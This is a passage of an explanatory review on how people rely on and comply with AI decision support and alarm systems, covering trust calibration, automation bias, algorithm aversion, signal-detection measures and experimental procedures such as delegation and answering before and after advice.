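# How purpose statements and attention maps affect reliance on and compliance with AI decision support

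## Why might an explanation change how people use an AI's advice?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a judgement, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended action, and leaves the decision to them. Pilots, doctors and recruiters use such systems. Many now come with an explanation, such as a line of text about the system's purpose or a coloured overlay on the part of an image that most influenced its output. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how these explanations affect people's decisions, because people need to know when to follow the advice for it to help them.

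Suppose a clinic uses software to label photographs of the retina "healthy" or "diseased", and a nurse decides which patients to send to a specialist. Most of the labels are right, but some are wrong. The nurse can look at the photographs herself, but she has less training than the specialist and many patients waiting. The clinic gains nothing from the software if she ignores it, but if she follows every label, her own judgment adds nothing and the software's mistakes go uncorrected.

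### Trust and use

What the nurse thinks of the software and what she does with it are separate matters, though everyday talk uses "trust" for both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent in this sense can be a machine or another person. (Later researchers also split trust into a belief that the system is competent and a feeling of security in depending on it.)

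Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A belief, such as the nurse's belief that the software caught a difficult case last week, shapes the attitude. The attitude shapes an intention to go by the labels, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because people who trust a system may have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter, so a nurse who doubts the software may still follow it at the end of a long shift. Lee and See use "reliance" to mean any use of automation, a broader sense than the word has in later experiments on AI advice.

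Lee and See's definition of trust is the most common in the field, but researchers have not all agreed on it. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 experiments and user studies published between 2023 and mid-2025. Six cited Lee and See's definition. Four cited a definition from organisational psychology that treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Twelve gave no definition. In 24 of the 33, the researchers measured trust only by asking participants about it. A higher trust rating in such a study is evidence about participants' attitudes, but it does not show whether they made different decisions.

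### When trust fits the tool

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

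Trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose the retina software is correct on 95 of 100 sharp photographs and on 60 of 100 blurred ones, but the nurse trusts it about equally on both. Lee and See would say her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust.

Calibration is hard to check from questionnaires because nobody knows what accuracy a trust rating of five out of seven corresponds to. Decisions are easier to score because the nurse either follows the label or overrides it, and the label is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

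| | The label is right | The label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse follows it | Correct decision | Over-use: she adopts the software's error |
| The nurse overrides it | Under-use: she throws away a correct answer | Correct decision: she catches the error |

Appropriate use means following the right labels and overriding the wrong ones. A little algebra shows why the simple rate of agreement with an AI is a poor measure of it. Let *p* be the share of labels that are right, *a* the share of right labels that the nurse follows, and *b* the share of wrong labels that she follows. With only two possible labels, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, so her share of correct decisions is

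*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Say the software is right 80% of the time, and the nurse follows 95% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. She is then correct in 88% of cases, better than the software alone. Now add an explanation that makes every label more persuasive, so that she follows 98% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Her agreement with the software climbs from 84% to about 90%, and her accuracy drops to about 86%. (The figures are invented.)

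Agreeing with the software more often can raise or lower her accuracy. If her rates of following right and wrong labels had both risen by the same amount, her accuracy would have improved, because the software is right more often than not. Her accuracy falls when she already follows nearly all the right labels, because most of the labels she could still be persuaded to follow are wrong.

### Over-use and under-use

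Researchers have names for both bad outcomes in the table. Automation bias is the over-use of automated advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

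*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both reliance and compliance. Eighty students did a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had an automated monitoring aid. Skitka's group told those students that the aid could fail but that their gauges were always accurate. On six events, the aid did not alert them, and they missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the students without the aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

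The students with the aid still did better over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it, so the aid helped on balance even though they over-used it. They also underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. By Lee and See's definitions, their beliefs leaned towards distrust, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions they received.

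Experts do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made the suggestions up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones.

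*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compares correct and incorrect decision support with no support. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Part of the harm may come from changes in where people look. The radiology news site AuntMinnie covered a mammography study in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists looked less often and more briefly at cancers when the AI had wrongly suggested that there was none, and the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39%.

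Researchers have also studied why people under-use algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a commuter who picks a bad route herself shrugs it off, but if her GPS picked it, she hesitates to use the GPS again.

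In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, with the true result after each. Others saw only their own forecasts, saw both their own and the model's, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus over ten further rounds. The model outperformed people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human.

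Researchers disagree about how general the aversion is. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, of −0.21 standard deviations. It varies strongly with context, and they think it is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the meta-analysis's main result is that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Forecasting product sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer does not meet the second. This suggests that patients at the retina clinic might be wary of its software however accurate it is.

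Differences between the experiments may account for some of the contrast between these findings, in which people seem to trust machines too much or too little. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made sure that people saw the model err. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for each mammogram as they rated it, while Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and themselves for all ten rounds before seeing any of the ten forecasts.

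### What explanations are supposed to do

One suspected cause of algorithm aversion is that people cannot see how the system works. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the attempt to remedy this. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, describe it as making an AI's processes and outputs more understandable by explaining them. The explanations take several forms:

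- A purpose statement is a short text on what the system is for, such as "this software screens retinal photographs for signs of diabetes".
- Feature explanations pick out the inputs that weighed most in an output, and for a picture the usual form is an attention map, a heat map of the regions that did so.
- With example-based explanations, the user sees the new case next to similar past cases whose correct labels are known.
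- Rules set out the conditions under which the system gives one answer or another, often as a decision tree.
- A confidence display shows how probable the answer is by the system's own estimate.

Explanations are meant to help people see when to follow the AI. If the attention map for a "diseased" label highlights the black border of the photograph instead of the retina, the nurse has a reason to override the label. Maehigashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which explaining an algorithm, or the reasons for its errors, brought people's trust closer to its actual reliability and reduced their aversion to it. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the North American society of radiologists, that showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons could also help against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the AI.

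Explanations are supposed to make people follow AI both more and less, which is possible only if they are selective, raising *a* in the formula above while lowering *b*. The worry is that both go up, because an explanation looks like a reason to accept an answer whether or not the answer is correct. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* argues that a fluent explanation may make a chatbot's answer more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak.

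The evidence doesn't settle whether explanations help or harm. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 20 examined explainability. In several, explanations raised trust and use, particularly heat maps in complex visual tasks. In others, they added mental effort, slowed people down or left trust unchanged. Both the hope that explanations help and the worry that they harm predict a rise in trust.

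The two forms of explanation may also have different effects, because a purpose statement is the same for every photograph. It may change how much the nurse trusts the software overall, and it can alert her to a patient the software was never meant for, but it can't help her spot one wrong label among ordinary cases. An attention map changes with the photograph, so it might help her spot a wrong label if maps for wrong labels look different from maps for correct ones and she can tell the difference.

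Timing also matters. The nurse can hand a photograph over to the software before she sees its answer, which researchers in recent experiments call reliance. Or she can see the answer first and then accept or reject it, which they call compliance (research on alarms uses both words differently). She sees the attention map for the current photograph too late for it to affect the first choice, though maps she saw earlier may influence that choice. A purpose statement can be on the screen for either choice. Does the same explanation affect reliance and compliance in the same way?

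## What do reliance and compliance mean in research on alarms?

Alarm researchers used the words "reliance" and "compliance" before researchers on AI advice did, and in a different sense. In Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students sorted items in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning that was either on or off. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warning was, but they kept responding to warnings that were not valid. Meyer suggested that people's trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance.

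Compliance with an alarm means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance on silence means taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. Suppose a nurse has several patients on monitors that sound when a patient's oxygen drops. She complies if she goes to the bed when a monitor sounds, and she relies on silence if she gets on with other work until then. She knows the monitor's output in both cases, because silence is an output too, whereas a person relies on an AI adviser before seeing its answer.

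### Two probabilities

When the alarm sounds, the nurse needs to know how likely an emergency is. This probability is the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV). When the alarm is silent, she needs to know how likely it is that there is no emergency, which is the negative predictive value (NPV).

Manufacturers more often know two other figures: the hit rate *h*, which is the share of emergencies that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of safe periods that do. Bayes's theorem gets from these to the predictive values with the help of the base rate *b*, the share of all periods that contain an emergency. True alarms make up *hb* of all periods, and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *b*). The PPV is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

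PPV = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

The same reasoning for silence gives

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*].

Suppose the base rate is 0.1, the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1. Of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an emergency, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them. It also sounds in 90 of the 900 safe periods. Half of the 180 alarms are therefore true, so the PPV is 0.50. The monitor is silent in 820 periods, of which 810 are safe, so the NPV is about 0.99.

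These two values should guide different decisions. Let *m* be how bad it is to miss an emergency and *c* how bad it is to make a needless trip to the bed. When the alarm sounds, the nurse should go if PPV × *m* is greater than (1 − PPV) × *c*. When the monitor is silent, she should stay away if (1 − NPV) × *m* is less than NPV × *c*. With the figures above, she should go to every alarm if a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip, and she should ignore silent monitors unless a missed emergency is more than 81 times worse. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) credits a 2004 paper by Meyer with the general result that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV.

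Misses can reasonably affect compliance as well as reliance. If the monitor caught only half of the emergencies, with the same false-alarm rate, its NPV would fall to 0.94 and its PPV to 0.36, because it would give fewer true alarms but just as many false ones. It would then be sensible for a nurse to comply less.

Designers can also trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. If the manufacturer lowers it so that the monitor catches 97% of emergencies, and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.25 as a result, the NPV rises slightly, to above 0.99, but the PPV drops to 0.30. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, note that designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Emergencies are also rare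 in most real settings, which lowers the PPV further, and in some air traffic control systems more than half of the alarms may be false. People may then respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Do false alarms affect only compliance?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two responses apart. They gave 32 students two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target, and they pressed a key whenever a gauge left its safe range, which took some mental arithmetic to judge. One group had no help with the gauge. The other three had a spoken alarm, and over 80 trials, 40 of which contained a failure, these alarms behaved as follows:

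- The perfect alarm caught all 40 failures and was never false.
- The false-alarm-prone alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss-prone alarm was never false but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm could therefore have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because it never missed a failure. To check whether they did, the researchers measured how well the students tracked the ball before any failure or alarm. Average tracking error was 243 in this group, and no more than 131 in the perfect-alarm group or the group without an alarm. Dixon and his co-authors infer that the students kept looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent, and that false alarms had therefore reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

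Misses had a narrower effect. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41) and much faster than those with the false-alarm-prone one (1.69). They watched the gauge when the alarm was silent and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

The effect of false alarms on reliance depends on how it is measured, though. When there was no failure and no alarm, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms correctly reported no failure 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect alarm. The false alarms made students attend more to the gauge but barely changed their final answers.

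Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots, who did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. With a lower alert threshold, the pilots complied less but tracked better. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In the simplest version of the alert, the lower threshold raised false alarms from 10 to 16 but cut misses from 10 to 4, so the pilots had good reason to rely more on silence. They also faced far fewer false alarms than the students in the gauge experiment.

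Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that an asymmetry like the one in the gauge experiment can't show that two separate processes are at work. A single level of trust could produce the same asymmetry if false alarms reduced trust a lot, misses reduced it slightly, and compliance fell only after a large loss of trust.

Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, used a stricter test called state-trace analysis. If a single quantity, overall trust, drove both responses and both rose with it, an aid that got more compliance than another couldn't also get less reliance. Participants in the experiment searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% accurate and prone to either false alarms or misses. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, and misses did the reverse. So a miss-prone aid got more compliance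 and less reliance than an equally accurate aid prone to false alarms, which a single quantity can't explain. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models in a similar task and also concluded that more than one process was involved.

### Measuring compliance and reliance against a baseline

A person who reports a target after 80% of alarms might have reported most of those targets without the alarms. Wiczorek and her co-authors accounted for this by including trials without an aid and using signal detection theory, a standard model of how people decide whether something is present.

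In this theory, each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target. Images with a target give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. The viewer reports a target whenever the evidence is above a cutoff, C, which researchers can work out from her hit rate and false-alarm rate:

C = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A cutoff of zero means that the viewer has no leaning either way. A negative cutoff means that she readily reports targets, and a positive one means that she is reluctant to. Someone who takes account of the aid should lower her cutoff after an alert and raise it after silence, which gives the two measures:

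- Compliance = C(control) − C(alert)
- Reliance = C(no alert) − C(control)

C(control) is the cutoff in trials without an aid. An invented case shows how the measures work.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cutoff C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | .80 | .20 | 0.00 |
| After an alert | .93 | .45 | −0.68 |
| After silence | .50 | .05 | 0.82 |

This viewer's compliance is about 0.68, and her reliance is about 0.82. Their sum, about 1.50, is the distance between her cutoff after an alert and her cutoff after silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses that distance to measure how much weight a person gives the aid, and compares each cutoff with its best possible value.

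The best cutoff is simple to calculate if both kinds of error are equally bad and the aid's errors are unrelated to the viewer's. After an alert, it is the natural logarithm of (1 − PPV)/PPV, divided by the viewer's own ability to tell the images apart. In signal detection theory, this ability is d′, or z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which is about 1.68 for this viewer without the aid. If the PPV and NPV are both .90, the best cutoffs are about −1.31 after an alert and 1.31 without one. She moved her cutoff in the right direction both times, but only a little over half as far as she should have.

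### Testing predictive values directly

Wiczorek and colleagues applied these measures to 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. The students saw each grid for two seconds, and half the grids contained a 3. In the aided trials, a red or green cue appeared two seconds before the grid to indicate "threat" or "no threat". Correct answers earned ten points and wrong ones lost ten, so both kinds of error carried the same penalty.

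The researchers varied one predictive value at a time. To test whether PPV affected the students' reliance, they gave two groups cues with an NPV of .90 and a PPV of either .75 or .95. To test whether NPV affected compliance, they gave the other two groups cues with a PPV of .90 and an NPV of either .75 or .95. Neither effect should have appeared.

Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was .75 or .95, but reliance depended heavily on the PPV. Students took account of green cues when 95% of red cues were correct, but their reliance was indistinguishable from zero when only 75% were. Green cues were equally accurate in both groups. Bayes's theorem implies that the aid with the lower PPV missed slightly fewer targets (about 8%, against 11%) but raised false alarms on far more of the grids without a target (about 31%, against 5%). The students' response times showed the same asymmetry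 between reliance and compliance.

Each group had only 15 students, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the NPV on compliance. The effect of the PPV on reliance is better supported, and it agrees with the tracking results in the gauge experiment. The students also used the aid too little overall. If they had simply followed the more accurate cues, their d′ would have been 3.03, but their average with those cues never exceeded 2.39.

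### Why would false alarms make people doubt silence?

One possible reason is that false alarms may lower people's overall opinion of the system more than misses do, because an alarm with no emergency is obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. The experiment with blurred digits counts against a simple version of this explanation, because every trial had a visible cue and the students learned after each trial whether they had been right. People might still pay more attention to red cues than to green ones.

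People may also be especially afraid of missing something. In that case, any doubt about the system, whether from false alarms or misses, will make them check when it is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested for this with 72 students and a similar digit task. The students could give up two points to see the image again before they answered. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points at stake were the same for both groups.

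In the cancer version, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often re-checked both kinds of cue. In the tissue version, students with the same aid re-checked much less. Across all aids, students re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both were equally accurate, which fits a fear of missing something. This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had also expected the lower-risk framing to reduce re-checking with the other aids, but it did not. The predicted interaction between risk, type of aid and type of cue appeared in the averages but was not statistically significant.

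Dixon's group proposed another explanation. If the nurse expects many false alarms, she may look at her patients between alarms so that she can judge the next one faster. She would then rely less on silence even if she were certain that silence meant safety. If the students in the gauge experiment used this strategy, it didn't work, because they responded to alarms more slowly.

### One kind of trust or two?

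Some researchers describe compliance and reliance as expressions of two kinds of trust, one in alarms and one in silence. The behavioural results show that a single quantity can't account for both behaviours, but they don't settle whether there are two kinds of trust. The nurse could have one general attitude to the monitor and still hold different beliefs about how often its alarms are true and how often its silence is safe. Her behaviour could also depend on things other than trust, such as her workload.

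Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, measured trust as well as behaviour. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and also dealt with a signalling system. Each participant used a 90% reliable version of the system and a 60% reliable one. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Participants rated their trust on the three bases Lee and See had proposed: performance (how well the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do).

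In this experiment, false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. The researchers then tested whether trust was a mediator, meaning a variable that carries an effect from its cause to its outcome. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

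False alarms affected compliance through purpose-based trust and reliance through process-based trust, but only in the high-risk group. False alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but this is compatible with an effect through process-based trust, which can be too small to show up in the total or be cancelled by an opposite effect through another route. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, adds that false alarms first changed participants' trust in the system's performance, which changed the other kinds of trust, which in turn changed behaviour. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three bases of trust.

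Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. They argue that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and have something to lose. An alarm forces the nurse to choose whether to go to the bed, but silence rarely forces a choice, so she may look or not look out of habit. This explains how misses could change reliance other than through trust. However, the experimenters didn't manipulate trust itself, so the mediation could be due to some other opinion of the system that goes along with trust. The split between purpose and process also comes from a single experiment with many possible paths, and would need replication before anyone built on it.

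### Telling people how reliable the alarm is

If compliance and reliance should each depend on their own predictive value, telling people those values might improve both. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested this with 60 participants who kept a swarm of simulated drones level while looking for people in the drones' photographs. A detector sounded an alert when it identified a threat. Participants could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from flying. The researchers counted compliance as reporting a threat after an alert without checking the photographs, and reliance as neither reporting a threat nor checking the photographs when the detector was silent.

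Each participant used a weaker detector and a better one. One group knew each detector's overall accuracy (74% and 90%). Another knew how often its alarms were correct (PPV, 54% and 78%) and how often its silence was correct (NPV, 92% and 97%). A third knew how often it detected real threats (87% and 93%) and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat (69% and 89%). These last rates are the hardest to use because people have to combine them with the base rate. Du and her co-authors give the example of an airport scanner that is right for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are true.

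| What participants knew | Compliance, weaker detector | Compliance, better detector | Reliance, weaker detector | Reliance, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 32% | 58% | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values | 18% | 48% | 84% | 91% |
| Hit and correct-silence rates | 33% | 55% | 38% | 60% |

The type of information had a large effect on reliance and no significant effect on compliance. Participants who knew the predictive values relied on silence most. Participants who knew the hit and correct-silence rates scored lower on the two tasks combined than those who knew the predictive values or the overall accuracy.

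Du and colleagues call reliance appropriate when its rate is close to the negative predictive value (NPV), so that people check about 3% of silent trials if 3% of them hide a threat. This standard is doubtful. Participants couldn't tell in advance which silent trials hid a threat, so checking was worthwhile on either all of them or none. Detecting a threat earned at most five points, so with the better detector a check during silence gained at most 0.15 points on average, and the best policy may have been never to check. After an alert from the weaker detector, a check could gain up to 2.3 points on average, because 46% of those alerts were false. Much of the checking after alerts, which the researchers regard as excessive, may therefore have been sensible.

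The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, although with the weaker detector their reliance ranged from 38% to 84%. The researchers suggest that their single rating scale may have missed real differences, or that participants based their ratings on how well the detector performed, which was the same for every group.

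## How do experiments on AI advice separate reliance from compliance?

A patient monitor is silent most of the time, but the retina software labels every photograph. Without silence, the nurse who uses it can't rely on it in the sense alarm researchers meant. A "healthy" label could count as silence and a "diseased" label as an alarm, but other AI advice, such as which of two job candidates to choose, has no such equivalents. Some researchers on AI advice therefore redefined reliance as handing a case to the AI before seeing its answer, and compliance as accepting an answer after seeing it.

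The older distinction depends on which output the machine gave, and the newer one depends on when the person chooses. If "healthy" counts as the absence of an alarm, a nurse who reads that label and sends the patient home is relying in the older sense and complying in the newer one. Findings about alarms, such as that false alarms reduce compliance more than misses do, may therefore not hold for AI advice, even though the terms are the same.

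### What different researchers mean by the words

The newer definitions are not standard even in research on AI. Maehigashi and colleagues define reliance as dependence on an AI, "such as delegating a task", and compliance as acceptance of its outputs. They present both as extensions of definitions in two reviews from 2021. But those earlier definitions conflict, and neither review uses "reliance" to mean delegation.

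In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) define compliance and reliance much as alarm researchers do. A person complies when she actively follows a recommendation or responds to an alarm. She relies on the system passively, by letting it work without correcting it or taking over, as a driver does when she lets an automated parking system finish. They define delegation separately as giving the system a task that the person could have done herself. They consider it a stronger sign of trust than reliance because she has to trust the system more than her own ability.

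Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed the methods of 83 papers. They measure reliance by how often participants ask for a recommendation, and compliance by how often they follow one. Asking is a smaller commitment than delegating, since a nurse who asks for a label can still ignore it. An earlier passage in the paper reverses the two definitions.

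Later papers still use "reliance" and "compliance" inconsistently. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) propose a model of how people come to trust and use AI. They give the alarm senses of both words in a table of definitions, but then describe reliance in the text as delegation of a task. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use "reliance" for following advice that a person has already seen, which Maehigashi's group would call compliance. Anyone comparing two experiments therefore has to look at what the participants did rather than which term the paper uses.

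### Choosing who decides

In a delegation procedure, the nurse looks at a photograph and chooses whether she or the software will label it. If she chooses the software, its label appears and counts as the answer. If she chooses herself, she labels the photograph and may never find out how the software would have labeled it. Maehigashi and colleagues used this kind of procedure to measure reliance.

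When she chooses, she knows what the photograph looks like, how confident she is that she can read it, and what she has learned about the software so far. A purpose statement on the screen can affect her choice, but the attention map for this photograph appears with the label, after she has chosen, so it can affect only later choices.

She also sees the map only if she delegates. A nurse who hands over three of the first ten photographs sees three labels and three maps. One who distrusts the software from the start and hands over no photographs sees none, so she gets no evidence that might change her mind. Researchers can randomly assign people to clear or confusing maps, but in this procedure they don't control how many maps each person sees.

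If accuracy is all that matters, the nurse should delegate when she expects the software to do better than she would on a photograph like this one. Workload also affects her decision. Kohn and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's proposal that operators are biased towards manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. The delegation rate therefore depends on all of these factors as well as trust.

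In a milder version of this procedure, which Vereschak and colleagues found in six studies, participants make both kinds of choice, first whether to ask for a recommendation and then whether to follow it. An explanation shown with the recommendation comes too late to affect the request, but it can still affect whether participants follow the recommendation.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In the simplest procedure, which is also the most common in that survey (46 studies), the nurse sees the photograph and the software's label, then accepts or rejects the label. If there is an attention map, she can see it when she chooses, so it can affect the current choice as well as later ones. She sees every label and map, whatever she does with them.

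Once the nurse sees a label, she has to judge whether it is more likely to be right than wrong, given everything she can see, including her own reading of the photograph. Suppose she is right on 90% of photographs and the software is right on 80%, their errors are unrelated, and she is equally sure of all her readings. She should never delegate, because she is more accurate than the software. When a label matches her reading, it has a .72/.74, or about 97%, chance of being right, so she should accept it. When a label contradicts her reading, its chance of being right is only .08/.26, or about 31%, so she should reject it. A nurse who knows exactly how accurate the software is should therefore accept about 74% of its labels, even though she should never delegate to it.

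With this procedure, researchers don't record what the participant would have answered alone, so if she accepts a correct label, they can't tell whether it changed her mind or matched what she already thought. The label may also influence how she reads the photograph, in which case she may not know either.

### Answering before and after the advice

One remedy is to have the nurse answer twice. She labels the photograph on her own, sees the software's label, and then gives a final answer, either keeping or changing her first. The format comes from psychological research on how people use each other's advice. Vereschak and colleagues found it in 14 studies.

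When she gives her final answer, she has the same information she would have in the accept-or-reject procedure, but she has also already committed to a first answer. An attention map shown with the label can affect only her final answer for that photograph, though it might affect her first answers to later photographs, for example by teaching her where to look.

When participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can see whether it changed their answer. Vereschak and colleagues describe one measure of this, the switch ratio, which is based on how often participants who at first disagreed with a system ended up following it. They also point out that people outside experiments rarely receive a recommendation after deciding.

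The first answer may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. People tend to give their own opinions too much weight compared with advice, and having to state an opinion may make this worse. The nurse also has to read the photograph properly before the label appears, a step she could skip if she only had to accept or reject the label. I would guess that people follow the same software less often when they answer twice.

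Vereschak and colleagues do not settle how far findings from one procedure apply to another. They note that in most of the studies, the researchers gave no reason for the procedure they used.

### Why the raw rates are not comparable

If the nurse ignores the software completely, she never hands over a photograph in a delegation procedure, so her reliance is zero. In an accept-or-reject procedure, she still accepts every label that matches her own reading. With accuracies of .9 and .8 and unrelated errors, she and the software are both right on .9 × .8 = 72% of photographs and both wrong on .1 × .2 = 2%. Their labels also match when both are wrong, because there are only two possible labels. She therefore accepts 74% of the software's labels without using any of them.

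More generally, if *s* is her accuracy and *q* is the software's, the share of matching labels is

*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*).

The agreement baseline is the acceptance rate of someone who ignores the AI, which is 74% in this example. Someone who follows the AI blindly scores 100% in both procedures, so reliance ranges from 0 to 100% and compliance from 74% to 100%.

Now suppose that one group of nurses with these accuracies delegates 50% of photographs and another group accepts 87% of labels. The second group seems much more willing to use the software. But if the first group picks photographs to delegate at random, the software's label differs from the nurse's own reading on only 26% of them, so delegating changes 13% of the final answers. The second group's acceptance rate is 13 points above the baseline, so the software changes 13% of their answers too. (Real nurses would probably delegate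 the photographs they find hard, where labels differ from their own readings more often.)

The baseline also depends on task difficulty. If the photographs are blurred and the nurse is right on only 60% of them, while the software is still right on 80%, the share of matching labels falls to .48 + .08 = 56%. Her acceptance rate drops by 18 points, although she ignores the software on both kinds of photograph. Researchers who looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that difficulty makes people less willing to follow AI advice.

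Researchers also cannot safely calculate the baseline from the two accuracies, because people and software often fail on the same images. If the nurse's accuracy is .9 and the software's is .8, their labels match on 90% of photographs when the software is wrong on every one that the nurse gets wrong, and on 70% when they never fail on the same one. It is better to measure the baseline by having people label the same photographs without the software. Alarm researchers similarly compared people's cutoffs with and without an aid. Kohn and colleagues mention another solution, which is to have people answer first and count compliance only where their answer differs from the recommendation.

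### Measuring appropriate use

Schemmer and colleagues build on this idea. They object to the usual measures of appropriate use, which are the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they don't, because those measures include cases where the advice only confirmed what the person already thought. They use the answer-twice procedure and leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Two kinds of case remain, and each has its own score:

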